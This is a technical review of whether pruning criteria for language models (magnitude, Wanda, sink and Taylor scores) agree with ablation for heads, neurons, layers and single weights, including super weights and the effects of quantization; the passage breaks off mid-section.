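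| Model | Intact accuracy | Advantage of scoring reasoning tokens (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, 1.5 billion | 63.0% | 27.6 | 18.8 to 37.3 |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 74.0% | 32.2 | 26.4 to 38.6 |
| DeepSeek, 7 billion | 71.2% | −1.1 | −18.6 to 21.2 |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 91.2% | 20.5 | −7.4 to 38.4 |

The results for both larger models are inconclusive. In the larger Qwen model, the estimate is similar to those for the smaller models, but its interval includes zero. In the larger DeepSeek model, the three samples gave differences of −7.2, 22.8 and −18.8 points, so the average of −1.1 does not show that the choice of tokens has no effect. Each sample produces its own ranking of heads, and differences this large between samples mean that head scores from 128 worked solutions can be an unreliable guide to pruning a model of this size.

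The near-zero loss on answer tokens is probably not the whole explanation. Mishra also scored the answer tokens with the reasoning deleted from the context. This makes the answers hard to predict, with a loss well above 1, but pruning by this ranking was about as bad, with a disadvantage of 27.6 points in the smaller DeepSeek model and 35.9 in the smaller Qwen model. A model that has to answer immediately may depend on different heads from one that works through the problem.

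### Scores for single neurons

Most heads are large enough for ablation to have a measurable effect, but single neurons may not be. The smaller DeepSeek model has 250,880 feed-forward neurons, and Mishra found that ablating a typical one changed the loss by 0.000024, about a quarter of the change that disturbances the size of rounding errors can cause. Two rankings of single neurons from separate halves of the calibration data had a correlation of 0.06, compared with 0.37 for groups of 30 neurons and 0.78 for groups of 100.

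The noise ceiling from the first section limits how well a pruning criterion can correlate with the ablation ranking. If the ranking of single neurons has a self-correlation of 0.06, even a perfectly precise criterion that measures the same property should correlate with it at no more than about 0.24. With groups of 100 neurons, the limit rises to 0.88. A low correlation on single neurons is therefore almost no evidence of whether the criterion is any good.

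Mishra also ablated neurons in groups of 100 and compared each group's joint effect with the sum of its neurons' separate effects. Ablating the neurons together raised the loss in 45 of 50 groups, but the separate effects added up to a fall in loss in all 50. He concludes that the effects of individual neurons cancel. That may be true, but each separate measurement was below the noise floor, and a tiny systematic error repeated 100 times could give the same result.

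Mishra tried to isolate the attention heads specific to reasoning by subtracting each head's importance on other text from its importance on reasoning text. The new ranking differed from the original ranking about as much as it differed from itself when he recomputed it on different data, so there was no sign that it measured anything separate.

### The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2

One way to avoid noisy scores is to start with heads whose functions researchers already know. The best-studied example is the circuit that GPT-2 small uses for indirect object identification, the task of naming the person who receives something. After "Mary and John met, and John gave a drink to", for instance, the next word should be "Mary". Wang and colleagues identified 26 heads in this circuit in 2022. It works in three steps:

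1. Several groups of early heads detect that "John" occurs twice.
2. Inhibition heads use this information to steer later heads away from "John".
3. Name-mover heads attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it to the output.

Two more groups of heads complicate the comparison: negative name movers, which lower the probability of the correct name, and backup name movers, which take over the copying when the main name movers fail.

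Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026), in *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models*, checked which of these heads magnitude pruning removes. They ran GPT-2 small in a 32-bit format, ranked its 144 heads by the norm of their query weights and deleted the lowest without retraining. At 30% sparsity, this removed 10 of the 26 circuit heads. A random choice would remove about 8 on average and 10 or more about a fifth of the time, so pruning at this level did not spare the circuit heads or clearly remove more of them than chance would.

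The count does not show which heads were lost. At 30%, the negative name movers contributed nothing, and the name movers kept only 9% of their original contribution. At 50%, all the name movers, negative name movers and backup name movers were gone. A random choice of half the heads would include all four name movers that the paper lists only about 6% of the time, and would include the other two groups as well even less often. Query weights only help decide where a head attends, so a criterion that ignores the other weights can easily give a low score to a head that mainly writes the answer.

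Even so, magnitude pruning did less damage than random pruning. Faumi and Sumanathilaka measured how often the model preferred the correct name and its perplexity on simple stories, where lower perplexity means the model predicts the text better. Before pruning, the model preferred the correct name 94.8% of the time and had a perplexity of 11.5.

| Heads removed | Correct name, magnitude | Correct name, random | Perplexity, magnitude | Perplexity, random |
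|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 51.4% | 36.4% | 23.4 | 140.1 |
| 50% | 45.7% | 31.0% | 41.2 | 140.7 |
| 70% | 47.9% | 41.6% | 83.8 | 538.4 |

The random figures come from a single seed, so the exact gaps are uncertain, but magnitude pruning also beat random pruning on a second task. When GPT-2 had to complete a date range with a later year, accuracy after removing half the heads was 53.5% with magnitude pruning and 1.0% with random pruning, compared with 94.0% for the intact model. The norm of a head's query weights seems to be a fair guide to its general usefulness in GPT-2 small, although it misses the heads that matter most for choosing between names. Mishra found that a magnitude ranking left almost no accuracy, but the models, tasks and norms all differ, so the two results don't contradict each other.

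A head can also belong to a circuit without having a high ablation score. Ablating one name mover may do little because the backups take over, and ablating a negative name mover should improve the answer. Pruning heads by signed ablation score on this task would remove the negative name movers first, and the magnitude ranking also removed them early. Comparing pruned heads with circuit heads therefore tests whether pruning preserves a known mechanism, not whether two rankings agree.

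### Intact heads with damaged inputs

A head can remain in the network after pruning but no longer perform its function. Faumi and Sumanathilaka also pruned 30% of the feed-forward neurons by magnitude. All 26 circuit heads were still in place, but the model preferred the correct name only 17.7% of the time, its worst result on this task. One of the main name movers put 65% of its attention on the repeated name and 5% on the correct one. The name movers still copied a name to the output, but it was usually the wrong one.

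The paper's explanation for this is unreliable. It attributes the damage to magnitude pruning removing the largest neurons, which supposedly carry information about names and positions, but according to its methods section, the experiment removed the neurons with the smallest norms. Either the explanation is wrong, or the methods section is wrong and the experiment did the opposite of ordinary magnitude pruning, in which case it provides little evidence about ordinary magnitude pruning.

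Alternatively, magnitude pruning may have concentrated its deletions in a few layers. Faumi and Sumanathilaka removed an equal share of neurons from every layer when pruning at random, but ranked neurons across the whole model when pruning by magnitude, so a layer whose neurons all have small norms could lose most of them. The paper's other measurements are consistent with this. In the second of the 12 layers, magnitude pruning pushed the activations very far from their usual range, while random pruning of the same number of neurons hardly affected them.

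### How far pruning criteria agree with one another

If different pruning criteria choose different heads, they cannot all agree with ablation. In *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) compared three pruning criteria. Their own criterion, the sink score, is a head's average attention to the marker that opens every text. A head's attention weights must add up to 1 even when nothing in the text is relevant to it, and many heads put the surplus on this marker, which is called an attention sink. The heads with the highest sink scores are pruned first.

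Sok and colleagues tested this idea by ablating single heads in three models and measuring accuracy on a broad multiple-choice exam. Removing a head with a high sink score rarely changed accuracy. Removing one with a low score sometimes lowered accuracy but often made no difference. The sink score therefore seems to identify many redundant heads, but a low score doesn't mean a head is critical. Sok and colleagues report no rank correlation, and exam accuracy is a coarse measure of a single head's effect.

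They then compared the heads removed by the sink score with those removed by versions of Wanda and magnitude pruning that add up the weight scores for a whole head. The overlaps below are for the removal of an eighth of the heads:

| Model | Sink and magnitude | Sink and Wanda | Wanda and magnitude | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.125 | 0.219 | 0.344 | 0.125 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.116 | 0.304 | 0.225 | 0.086 |
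| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.081 | 0.380 | 0.138 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.105 | 0.445 | 0.130 | 0.075 |

The chance level depends on how each method spreads its deletions across layers. If each method could remove any number of heads from any layer, chance would be about 0.067. But each method appears to have removed the same number of heads from every layer it pruned. Gemma-3-4B has eight heads in each layer, and Sok and colleagues did not prune the first or last of its 34 layers. Removing one head from each of the other 32 layers would give overlaps in steps of 1/32, and the three published values in the first row are exactly 4/32, 7/32 and 11/32. Two random choices would match in 4 of the 32 layers on average, an overlap of 0.125. The chance column is based on the same assumption for the other models.

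On this reading, the sink and magnitude criteria agree on Gemma-3-4B exactly as often as two random rankings would. The sink score and Wanda overlap more, at 0.219, but seven matches where chance would give about four could still be luck. These two agree much more clearly in Llama and Qwen, at five to six times the chance level. In those models, Wanda and magnitude overlap at less than twice the chance level, even though weight magnitude is one of the two factors in Wanda's score.

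Accuracy depended heavily on which heads were removed. With an eighth of its heads removed, Gemma-3-4B averaged 64.1% over eight benchmarks using the sink score, 59.4% using Wanda and 54.3% using magnitude, compared with 64.8% before pruning. However, the best criterion depended on the measure. When a quarter of Llama-3.1-8B's heads were removed, the sink score gave higher accuracy than Wanda (63.1% compared with 57.2%) but nearly twice the perplexity (20.6 compared with 10.8).

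It can also depend on the model. Dewage, Pensky and colleagues (2026), in *Magnitude Profile Pruning*, pruned five models by several criteria without retraining. Three of the criteria add up weight scores over a head, using a Taylor score, Wanda or a simplified version of SparseGPT. The fourth is their own "magnitude profile", which ignores ordinary weights and gives a head credit only for rows or columns with unusually large norms. They used a 32-bit format for the two RoBERTa models, which are relatives of BERT, and a 16-bit format for the others. These are the perplexities after removing an eighth of the heads:

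| Model | Taylor | Wanda | SparseGPT | Magnitude profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-base | 8.2 | 8.9 | 11.2 | 10.0 |
| RoBERTa-large | 7.8 | 8.0 | 7.9 | 7.3 |
| OPT-6.7B | 28.5 | 42.5 | 257.9 | 18.5 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 11.1 | 1,608 | 142.3 | 20.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 93.6 | 107.0 | 75.3 | 22.5 |

Each criterion removed the same number of heads from a given model, so different perplexities mean that the criteria chose different heads. The choice hardly mattered in the RoBERTa models at this level, but in LLaMA-3-8B, perplexity was almost 150 times higher with Wanda than with the Taylor score. This may be because Wanda removed a few critical heads that the Taylor score kept, but Dewage and colleagues did not measure how much the two sets of heads overlapped or ablate single heads, so their results can't confirm this.

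Removing more heads sometimes seemed to help. In Mistral-7B, perplexity under the Taylor score was 93.6 with an eighth of the heads removed but 13.3 with a quarter removed. Both sets come from one ranking, so the larger set should contain the smaller one, and removing the extra heads must have undone most of the damage. Unless one of the figures is a mistake, some heads have opposing effects, which a ranking that scores each head separately cannot capture.

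Criteria can also differ in which layers lose the most heads. Choi and colleagues found that pruning by Taylor score removed heads mainly from BERT's lower layers, while pruning by their combination of Taylor score and attention entropy spread the removals more widely. Part of the difference between two rankings may therefore be between whole layers rather than individual heads.

### Closer agreement on whole attention layers

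Agreement is much better when the component is an entire attention layer. Saikumar and Varghese (2025), in *GatePrune*, score a layer using only its query and key weights:

m = ‖W_q W_kᵀ‖

The score m is the square root of the sum of the squared entries in the product of the two matrices. This product determines how much more attention the layer can give one token than another. If m is close to zero, every token receives nearly the same attention, and the layer can do little more than average over the text.

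They compared this score with ablation in the first version of LLaMA-13B, removing the attention from one of its 40 layers at a time and recording the increase in perplexity. The rank correlation between the score and the increase was 0.85. With 40 layers, the uncertainty is roughly 0.73 to 0.92, so the agreement is strong even at the lower end. The score also correlated at 0.91 with the size of the layer's output relative to its input.

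The ranking also worked when Saikumar and Varghese removed the 16 lowest-scoring attention layers together. Average accuracy on seven benchmarks fell only from 67.8% to 66.6%. A method that needs calibration data to rank the layers reached 66.4%.

Layers may be easier to rank than heads because their effects are larger and there are fewer of them. Depth also helps, because the later attention layers in this family of models tend to have small outputs relative to the residual stream, so any score that falls with depth will agree fairly well with ablation. In the second version of LLaMA-13B, the 16 lowest-scoring layers are numbers 23 to 36, 38 and 39. Fourteen of them are among the last 16 layers, an overlap of 0.78 with a rule that removes the end of the network.

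The score contains some information beyond depth, because it gave lower perplexity than the simple rule at every number of layers tested. One reason may be that it keeps layer 40. In the first version of the model, removing attention from layer 40 changed its block's output more than removing it from any layer the score selected. But Saikumar and Varghese do not report how well depth alone correlates with the ablation results, so it isn't clear how much of the 0.85 depth would explain.

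The score also might not work in other models. A layer with m = 0 gives every token the same attention, but the average it computes can still be large and important to later layers. Saikumar and Varghese prove only that a small m limits the part of the output that depends on choosing between tokens. The rest depends on the value and output weights, which the score does not measure.

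## Do the two kinds of score pick the same weights?

No published study ranks all the weights of a large language model by ablation. At one evaluation per second, ablating the weights of an eight-billion-parameter model one by one would take about 250 years, and most of the results would be noise. Mishra found that ablating a typical feed-forward neuron, which has thousands of weights, changes the loss by less than rounding errors can. Researchers therefore compare the sets of weights that different criteria delete, perturb weights in groups, or study the rare single weights whose effects are large enough to detect easily.

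### How far the masks overlap

*All-in-One* (2026) compares the weights that Wanda and SparseGPT delete with those that magnitude pruning deletes, in layer 14 of two language models. The table gives the share of deleted weights that both methods chose, the same figure as a Jaccard overlap, and the rank correlation between each method's scores and the weights' sizes:

| Model | Criterion | Shared deletions | Jaccard overlap | Rank correlation with magnitude |
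|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Wanda | 0.917 | 0.85 | 0.938 |
| Qwen3-4B | SparseGPT | 0.910 | 0.83 | 0.910 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Wanda | 0.942 | 0.89 | 0.962 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | SparseGPT | 0.925 | 0.86 | 0.933 |

If two random masks have the same sparsity, the expected share of one mask's deleted weights that the other also deletes equals that sparsity. When each method deletes half of the weights, the share expected by chance is therefore 0.5, or 0.33 as a Jaccard overlap, so the agreement here is very strong.

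Wanda multiplies a weight's size by the norm of its input, and the sizes vary far more than most of the norms do. If a layer's weights follow a bell curve around zero, the weight at the 90th percentile of size is 13 times as large as the one at the 10th. Multiplying by input norms that mostly lie within a factor of two or three of one another can't change the ranking of those weights very much.

Sok and colleagues found far less overlap between the attention heads that the same two criteria selected for removal from Llama-3.1-8B, less than twice the chance level. One likely reason is that adding up all the weights in a head averages out most of the variation in their size, so even modest differences in the inputs can change how the heads rank.

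In *The LLM Surgeon*, van der Ouderaa, Nagel and colleagues (2023) define a similar measure, "mask equivalence", for models that have lost half of their weights. Their formula divides the number of weights that both methods set to zero by the total number of weights, so identical masks would score 0.5. But their table gives identical masks 1.00, so they probably divided by the number of deleted weights instead, and the score expected by chance would again be 0.5.

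They used the measure to compare calibration languages under a single criterion, a second-order score based on the whole model's loss, whereas SparseGPT's score uses one layer's output. In OPT-125M, the masks from English and German text had an equivalence of 0.70, while those from French and Italian had 0.90. Changing the calibration language can therefore alter a mask more than switching from magnitude to Wanda did in the larger models. This comparison is loose because the paper describes the experiment in one place as deleting single weights and in another as deleting whole rows and columns.

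Work on image classifiers also found high overlap between closely related criteria. In *Bespoke vs. Prêt-à-Porter Lottery Tickets* (2020), the most similar masks for one network came from two criteria that differ only in whether they sum absolute values or squares. *Fantastic Weights and How to Find Them* (2023) reports that magnitude and two other criteria, applied to the same network during training, select similar sets of weights to prune.

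All of these figures compare pruning criteria with one another. They don't show that any of the criteria agrees with ablation.

### Why similar masks do different damage

When Sun and colleagues removed half the weights of LLaMA-7B, perplexity rose from about 5.7 to 17.3 with magnitude pruning but only to 7.3 with Wanda. Ilin and Richtarik found a similar gap in accuracy for LLaMA-3 8B. In a closely related model, the two methods share 94% of their deletions.

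A 6% disagreement about four billion deleted weights is more than 200 million weights, and these may have unusually large effects on the output. Suppose a layer has 4,096 uncorrelated inputs, one with a norm of 100 and the rest with a norm of 1, and its weights follow a standard normal distribution. For each output, magnitude pruning deletes the smaller half of the weights. The squared error from the ordinary inputs is about 290. In half of the outputs, magnitude pruning also deletes the weight on the extreme input, which adds about 1,430. Wanda almost always keeps that weight and deletes a weight on an ordinary input instead. The two methods share 99.98% of their deletions, but magnitude pruning causes more than three times as much squared error on average.

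Gupte and colleagues give a general form of this argument. They write the error in a layer's output as

Σ λᵢ‖ΔWvᵢ‖²

where ΔW is the change in the weights, the vᵢ are the independent directions in which the inputs vary, and λᵢ measures how strongly they vary along each one. Two masks can delete nearly the same weights and still differ greatly in the few directions with a large λᵢ.

Which weights are compared with one another can matter more than how they are scored. Van der Ouderaa and colleagues tested L-OBD, a criterion that scores a weight by its square times the average squared input. Within a layer, this gives the same ranking as Wanda. In Llama-2-7B, removing only 30% of the weights with L-OBD raised perplexity from 5.1 to 6,549, while magnitude pruning raised it to 6.0. With Wanda, perplexity on this model was only 6.4 after half the weights were removed. This is probably because Wanda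 compares weights that feed the same output, whereas van der Ouderaa and colleagues rank weights across the whole network. Errors in different layers' outputs are not on a common scale, so a global ranking can remove too many weights from a layer the model depends on.

### Single weights that ruin a model

*The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that removing a single weight, called a super weight, can destroy a model's ability to produce text. Setting the super weight of Llama-7B to zero raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 5.67 to 1,211 and lowered average accuracy on seven tasks from 70.1% to 35.1%. Removing the 7,000 other largest weights while keeping the super weight raised perplexity only to 6.08 and lowered accuracy only to 69.2%.

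They located the weight from activations, without testing weights one by one. The last matrix in a feed-forward block, called the down projection, turns a long vector of inputs into an update to the residual stream. In the layer numbered 2, a single prompt produced one extreme input, number 7,003, and one extreme output, number 3,968. Each output is a sum of inputs multiplied by weights. If one input and its weight are both extreme, their product dominates the sum:

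output j ≈ input k × weight from k to j

The positions of the two spikes therefore identify the weight. Yu and colleagues removed it, looked for new spikes and repeated the process until the largest activations had mostly disappeared. Most of the models they examined had three or fewer super weights, and the most in any model was six.

A super weight creates a huge activation that the residual stream carries through the later layers. Restoring this activation after removing the weight recovered only about 42% of the lost accuracy, so the weight must also act in other ways. Without the weight, the model tends to predict very common words. After "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model gave "cold" a probability of 81.4%, while the damaged model's top prediction was "the", at 9.0%.

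Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, repeated the deletion in ten models. For five of them, they used known super weights. For the other five, they removed two of the largest weights in the down projections:

| Model | Weights removed | Located by | Perplexity before | Perplexity after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 2 | activation spikes | 13.09 | 47,951 |
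| OLMo-7B | 2 | activation spikes | 9.59 | 42,024 |
| Phi-3-mini | 6 | activation spikes | 9.48 | 3,543 |
| Mistral-7B | 1 | activation spikes | 8.08 | infinite |
| Llama-3-8B | 3 | activation spikes | 7.44 | infinite |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 2 | magnitude | 8.92 | 8.92 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2 | magnitude | 9.51 | 9.51 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2 | magnitude | 11.96 | 11.96 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 2 | magnitude | 12.21 | 12.21 |
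| Gemma-2-9B-it | 2 | magnitude | 24.08 | 24.04 |

The models ran in a 16-bit format, except that the perplexities of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma come from 8-bit versions.

Subramanian and colleagues conclude that super weights do not occur in all language models, but their experiment can't support this because they did not search the second group for activation spikes. It does show that magnitude is a poor way to find critical weights. Removing the largest weights in Qwen2.5-1.5B had no effect on perplexity, even though they are bigger than the largest in OLMo-1B (1.20 compared with 0.83).

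Even for damage this extreme, the measured effect depends on the metric. Perplexity in OLMo-7B rose more than 4,000-fold, but accuracy on a multiple-choice science test fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%. The model could still often rank the correct answer highest among the four given.

### Whether a pruning criterion would have ranked them first

Yu and colleagues do not report how Wanda or gradient criteria rank the super weights, but their results allow some inferences.

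Ranking by magnitude would not put the super weight of Llama-7B first, because some of the 7,000 other weights removed in the experiment are larger. It does seem to be among the largest 7,001 of nearly seven billion weights, so magnitude pruning would keep it at any practical sparsity. But a researcher using magnitude to find the most critical weight could study thousands of unimportant ones first.

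Wanda should do much better, since Yu and colleagues searched for the same product of weight and input, but measured it on a single token. Wanda uses the input's norm over all tokens, which one spike can dominate. If an input is 1,000 on one token and 1 on 2,047 others, its norm is about 1,001, compared with 45 for an input that is always 1. A large weight on such an input would probably rank first among the weights that feed the same output. AWQ, a quantization method that also uses activations to find important weights, scaled up this super weight by a factor of 12 to protect it.

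But a high product does not prove that the model depends on a weight. In *Language models are getting harder to kill*, Wesel (2025) searched for super weights in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many alternative feed-forward networks, called experts. Every model tested had activation spikes that pointed to candidate weights, but only Qwen3-MoE stopped producing coherent text when Wesel removed those weights. Some spikes appeared with one prompt but vanished in an average over 100 varied prompts. The three super weights in Qwen3-MoE belong to experts that other researchers had already found indispensable as a whole.

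A gradient criterion's choices are harder to predict. The gradient for a weight is its input multiplied by an error signal from later layers. Subramanian and colleagues argue that the extreme input makes the gradient of a super weight unusually large, but they did not measure that gradient. The error signal could be very small, because a slight change to an entry that already dominates the residual stream has little effect after layer normalisation.

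Yu and colleagues' results fit this second possibility. They multiplied super weights by factors from 0 to 3 and found that a moderate increase slightly improved accuracy. In Llama-7B, accuracy on one task rose from 70.0% to 71.1%. If the loss is also nearly flat around a factor of 1 and rises steeply only as the weight approaches zero, a Taylor score could rank the most critical weight in the model below thousands of ordinary ones. Computing the gradients at the published positions would show whether it does.

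### Perturbing one channel at a time

The results on super weights cover only the extreme end of a ranking. *Looking for feedback*, a July 2026 forum post by an independent researcher, describes a broader experiment on channels. A channel is all the weights in a layer that multiply the same input. The researcher rounded one channel at a time to a 3-bit format, left the rest of the model unchanged, and measured the KL divergence between the original and perturbed predictions. The models were Qwen2.5-0.5B, Pythia-410M and SmolLM2-360M.

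The test compared this damage with scores derived from four quantization methods (AWQ, GPTQ, OWQ and SpQR) and with a gradient score. These methods use their scores to decide which weights to protect or how to round them. The gradient score squares the product of an input and the gradient of the loss with respect to that input, so it closely resembles a Taylor score. In the Qwen model, the gradient score had a rank correlation of about 0.87 with the measured damage, well above the other four scores.

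The order changed when the task was to pick the most damaging channels, and the score that best predicted damage over all channels was no longer the best. According to a reply in the same thread, about 52% of the channels selected by a corrected OWQ score were among the most damaging, compared with 46% for GPTQ, 41% for the gradient score and 38% for AWQ.

The four quantization scores agreed with one another well above chance, but mostly because they all depend on the size of the inputs. After the researcher controlled for input size, weight norm and layer, three of the four barely correlated with the damage. However, the correlations for GPTQ, OWQ and SpQR recovered substantially when the researcher also controlled for average gradient size.

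The experiment is the closest available match to ablating weights one at a time, but it rounds weights instead of deleting them. Rounding can leave a channel the model depends on almost unchanged if the channel's weights are already close to values that the 3-bit format can represent. The experiment also used simplified versions of the original scores. For instance, GPTQ adjusts the remaining weights to compensate for each rounding error, but the experiment omitted this step.

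### Features that survive pruning

In *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) asked whether pruning preserves the parts of a model that matter most. They used sparse autoencoders to study features instead of weights. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to express a model's activations as combinations of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers treat each direction as a feature, which may correspond to a recognisable concept.

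Borobia and colleagues trained autoencoders on Gemma 3 1B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B before and after pruning. A feature survived if the pruned model's dictionary contained a similar direction. They then took the 100 features with the closest matches and the 100 with the weakest, set each to zero in turn, and measured the KL divergence in the model's predictions:

| Model | Version | Surviving features | Lost features |
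|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | Intact | 0.695 | 0.696 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Wanda, 30% removed | 0.268 | 0.266 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Intact | 0.907 | 0.896 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Wanda, 30% removed | 0.684 | 0.686 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Intact | 0.497 | 0.498 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Wanda, 30% removed | 0.565 | 0.566 |

Borobia and colleagues conclude that a feature's survival does not predict its importance. But the divergences they report are suspiciously large for the removal of one feature out of thousands, of which the autoencoder uses only 64 at a time. The procedure replaces the model's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction, which misses 36% to 41% of their variance in the intact models. If they measured divergence from the unmodified model, most of each value probably comes from this reconstruction error, which is the same whichever feature is set to zero. The error could then hide a real difference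 between surviving and lost features. Subtracting the divergence caused by reconstruction alone would fix this.

The measure of how many features survive pruning is also uncertain. Two autoencoders trained on the same model from different random starting points shared fewer than 4% of their features, while autoencoders trained on the intact and lightly pruned models shared 50% to 80%. If the autoencoders for the intact and pruned models had the same starting point, some of their features may match only because training changed them little.

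Even a sound null result would be weak evidence about weights. A feature depends on many weights, so its direction can survive the removal of some critical ones or change when many redundant ones are removed. Borobia and colleagues did not ablate weights individually, so they did not test whether the ones Wanda removed were redundant.

Their perplexity measurements are more informative, because they show that Wanda damaged Gemma 3's predictions more than magnitude pruning did, even though it preserved more features. After losing 30% of its weights, the model kept 67% of its features with Wanda and 52% with magnitude pruning, but its perplexity rose from 64 to 822 with Wanda and to 333 with magnitude pruning.

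## Do the rankings survive a change of numerical format?

Most of the comparisons so far come from models in a 16-bit or 32-bit format. Engineers often convert a finished model to 8 or 4 bits to save memory, so they may apply a ranking from one format to a model in another. This conversion, called quantization, changes the model's weights, so other components may become critical. Even if the same components still matter, quantization can alter their ranking by making measurements too coarse to tell them apart.

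### What each format can represent

A floating-point number consists of a sign, an exponent and a fraction. The exponent selects a range between two powers of two, and the fraction selects a point within that range. Each extra fraction bit halves the gap between neighbouring values.

| Format | Exponent bits | Fraction bits | Largest value | Gap between values from 2 to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 8 | 23 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 0.00000024 |
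| FP16 | 5 | 10 | 65,504 | 0.00195 |
| BF16 | 8 | 7 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 0.0156 |

BF16 covers the same range as FP32 with far fewer values. FP16 is eight times more precise than BF16, but it cannot represent very large numbers.

INT8 and INT4 store whole-number codes instead, and a group of weights shares one step size. Harma, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Interplay between Sparsity and Quantization*, give a standard rule for m bits:

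s = (largest absolute weight in the group) / (2ᵐ⁻¹ − 1)

Quantization replaces each weight w with s · round(w/s), where s is the step size. The integer round(w/s) ranges from −127 to 127 in INT8 and from −7 to 7 in INT4. If the largest weight in an INT4 group has magnitude 0.7, the step is 0.7/7 = 0.1, and a weight of 0.26 becomes 0.3.

NF4, another 4-bit format, has 16 codes placed to suit weights that follow a bell curve. The codes are closest together near zero, where most weights lie. Relative to the largest weight in a block, the gaps between codes grow from 0.08 near zero to 0.30 at the extremes, whereas INT4 has gaps of 0.14 throughout. NF4 is only a storage format, so the model converts the weights back to floating point, usually 16-bit, before computing with them.

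### Effects too small for the format

Suppose a model has a loss of 3.000, and ablating heads A, B and C raises it by 0.001, 0.007 and 0.009. BF16 can represent 3.0000 and 3.0156 but nothing in between, so storing the losses in BF16 rounds the scores of A and B to 0 and C's to 0.0156. A and B are now tied, even though B's effect was seven times as large, and the gap between B and C has grown from 0.002 to 0.0156.

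A loss computed in BF16 is too coarse to show the effect of a typical neuron. The typical effect that Mishra measured for a feed-forward neuron, 0.000024, is about 100 times the FP32 gap but only 1/650 of the BF16 gap. Computing and averaging the loss in FP32 avoids this particular error, even if the model's weights are in BF16.

Rounding inside the model is harder to avoid. BF16 values between 64 and 128 are 0.5 apart, so if an entry of the residual stream is 100 and a head adds 0.2 to it, the entry stays at 100. Ablating that head then leaves the entry unchanged. These errors differ from token to token and partly average out over a large calibration set, so they distort an average score less than rounding the final loss does.

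### Ties between weights

Symmetric 4-bit codes have only eight magnitudes, from 0 to 7. In a group of 128 weights, at least 121 must therefore share their magnitude with another weight. If the weights follow a bell curve and the largest is 2.8 standard deviations from zero, the group looks roughly like this:

| Magnitude of code | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
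| Number of weights | 20 | 37 | 30 | 20 | 12 | 6 | 2 | 1 |

The effect on magnitude pruning depends on the sparsity level. Deleting 30% of the group, or 38 weights, means removing the 20 zeros and 18 of the 37 weights with magnitude 1. If the choice among the tied weights is random, about 76% of the deletions will match those made using the original weights. At 50% sparsity the match rises to about 92%, because only seven weights have to be chosen from a tied set. At 10% sparsity all the deleted weights are already zero, so pruning does no further damage.

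Rounding to INT4 can create ties between weights in the same group, but it never reverses their order by magnitude. It can reverse the order of weights in different groups. For example, a weight of 0.59 rounds to 0.4 in a group with a step of 0.4, while a weight of 0.45 rounds to 0.5 in a group with a step of 0.5. NF4 can reverse the order of two weights even in the same block, because its positive and negative codes have different magnitudes.

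Criteria that use activations face a further problem if the format also applies to activations. Sathyanarayanan and Xu (2026), in *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove*, studied 4-bit activations with one step size per token. The largest value sets the step, and any value below half a step becomes zero. If one input is 100 and the others are about 1, the step is 14.3 and all the others become zero. A Wanda score computed from such inputs would be zero for every weight except those on the extreme input. In the models they tested, the largest activation was typically 7 to 47 times the root-mean-square value, so most values did round to zero unless the researchers first spread out the extremes.

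### Head rankings in BF16 and NF4

The most direct comparison of rankings between formats concerns attention heads. In *Global Ranks Survive, Selected Heads Shift*, Chen, Kuo and Ou (2026) studied Qwen2.5-0.5B and Qwen2.5-1.5B (336 heads each) and Llama-3.2-1B (512 heads). They ran each model on 500 samples of web text of about 4,096 tokens each, and scored every head by the average attention that later tokens pay to the first token. This score, which is not an ablation score, is nearly the same as Sok and colleagues' sink score, a pruning criterion that removes the highest-scoring heads first.

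Chen and colleagues ranked the heads in BF16 and again in NF4, and compared the top 10%. They also ranked the NF4 heads on two separate halves of the text, which shows how much the selection varies without any change of format:

| Model | Rank correlation, BF16 and NF4 | Top heads kept | Top-k overlap, BF16 and NF4 | Top-k overlap, two halves of the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.980 | 26 of 34 | 0.619 | 0.943 |
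| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.990 | 30 of 34 | 0.789 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.983 | 46 of 52 | 0.793 | 0.962 |

Two random sets would overlap by about 0.05, so most of the selection survives. But the overlap between formats is well below the overlap between halves of the text, so sampling noise explains little of the change. If an engineer deleted the top 10% of heads by this score, 12% to 24% of the deleted heads would be different after quantization. With shorter texts of 512 or 2,048 tokens, the overlaps were between 0.70 and 0.76.

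The rankings also changed much more within some layers than the high whole-model correlations suggest. In the second-to-last layer of Qwen2.5-0.5B, the rank correlation among the 14 heads was only 0.033, so the old order barely predicted the new one. In the last two layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B, the correlations were 0.587 and 0.636, while no layer of the Llama model fell below 0.929. Changes like these within one layer barely affect the whole-model correlation. Randomly shuffling 14 heads with neighbouring ranks out of 336 would lower it by less than 0.0001 on average.

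The collapsed layer does not explain the changes at the top of the ranking. When Chen and colleagues substituted NF4 scores for the BF16 scores in the last two layers of Qwen2.5-0.5B, the top 34 heads stayed the same, so all eight replacements must come from score changes in other layers. Recomputing the whole ranking in NF4 requires few texts. Eight were enough to come within 10% of the overlap between the two halves for the two Qwen models, and 32 were enough for Llama.

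A change of text often mattered more than the change of format. Chen and colleagues recomputed the scores on 75 questions about long documents and compared the top 10% again:

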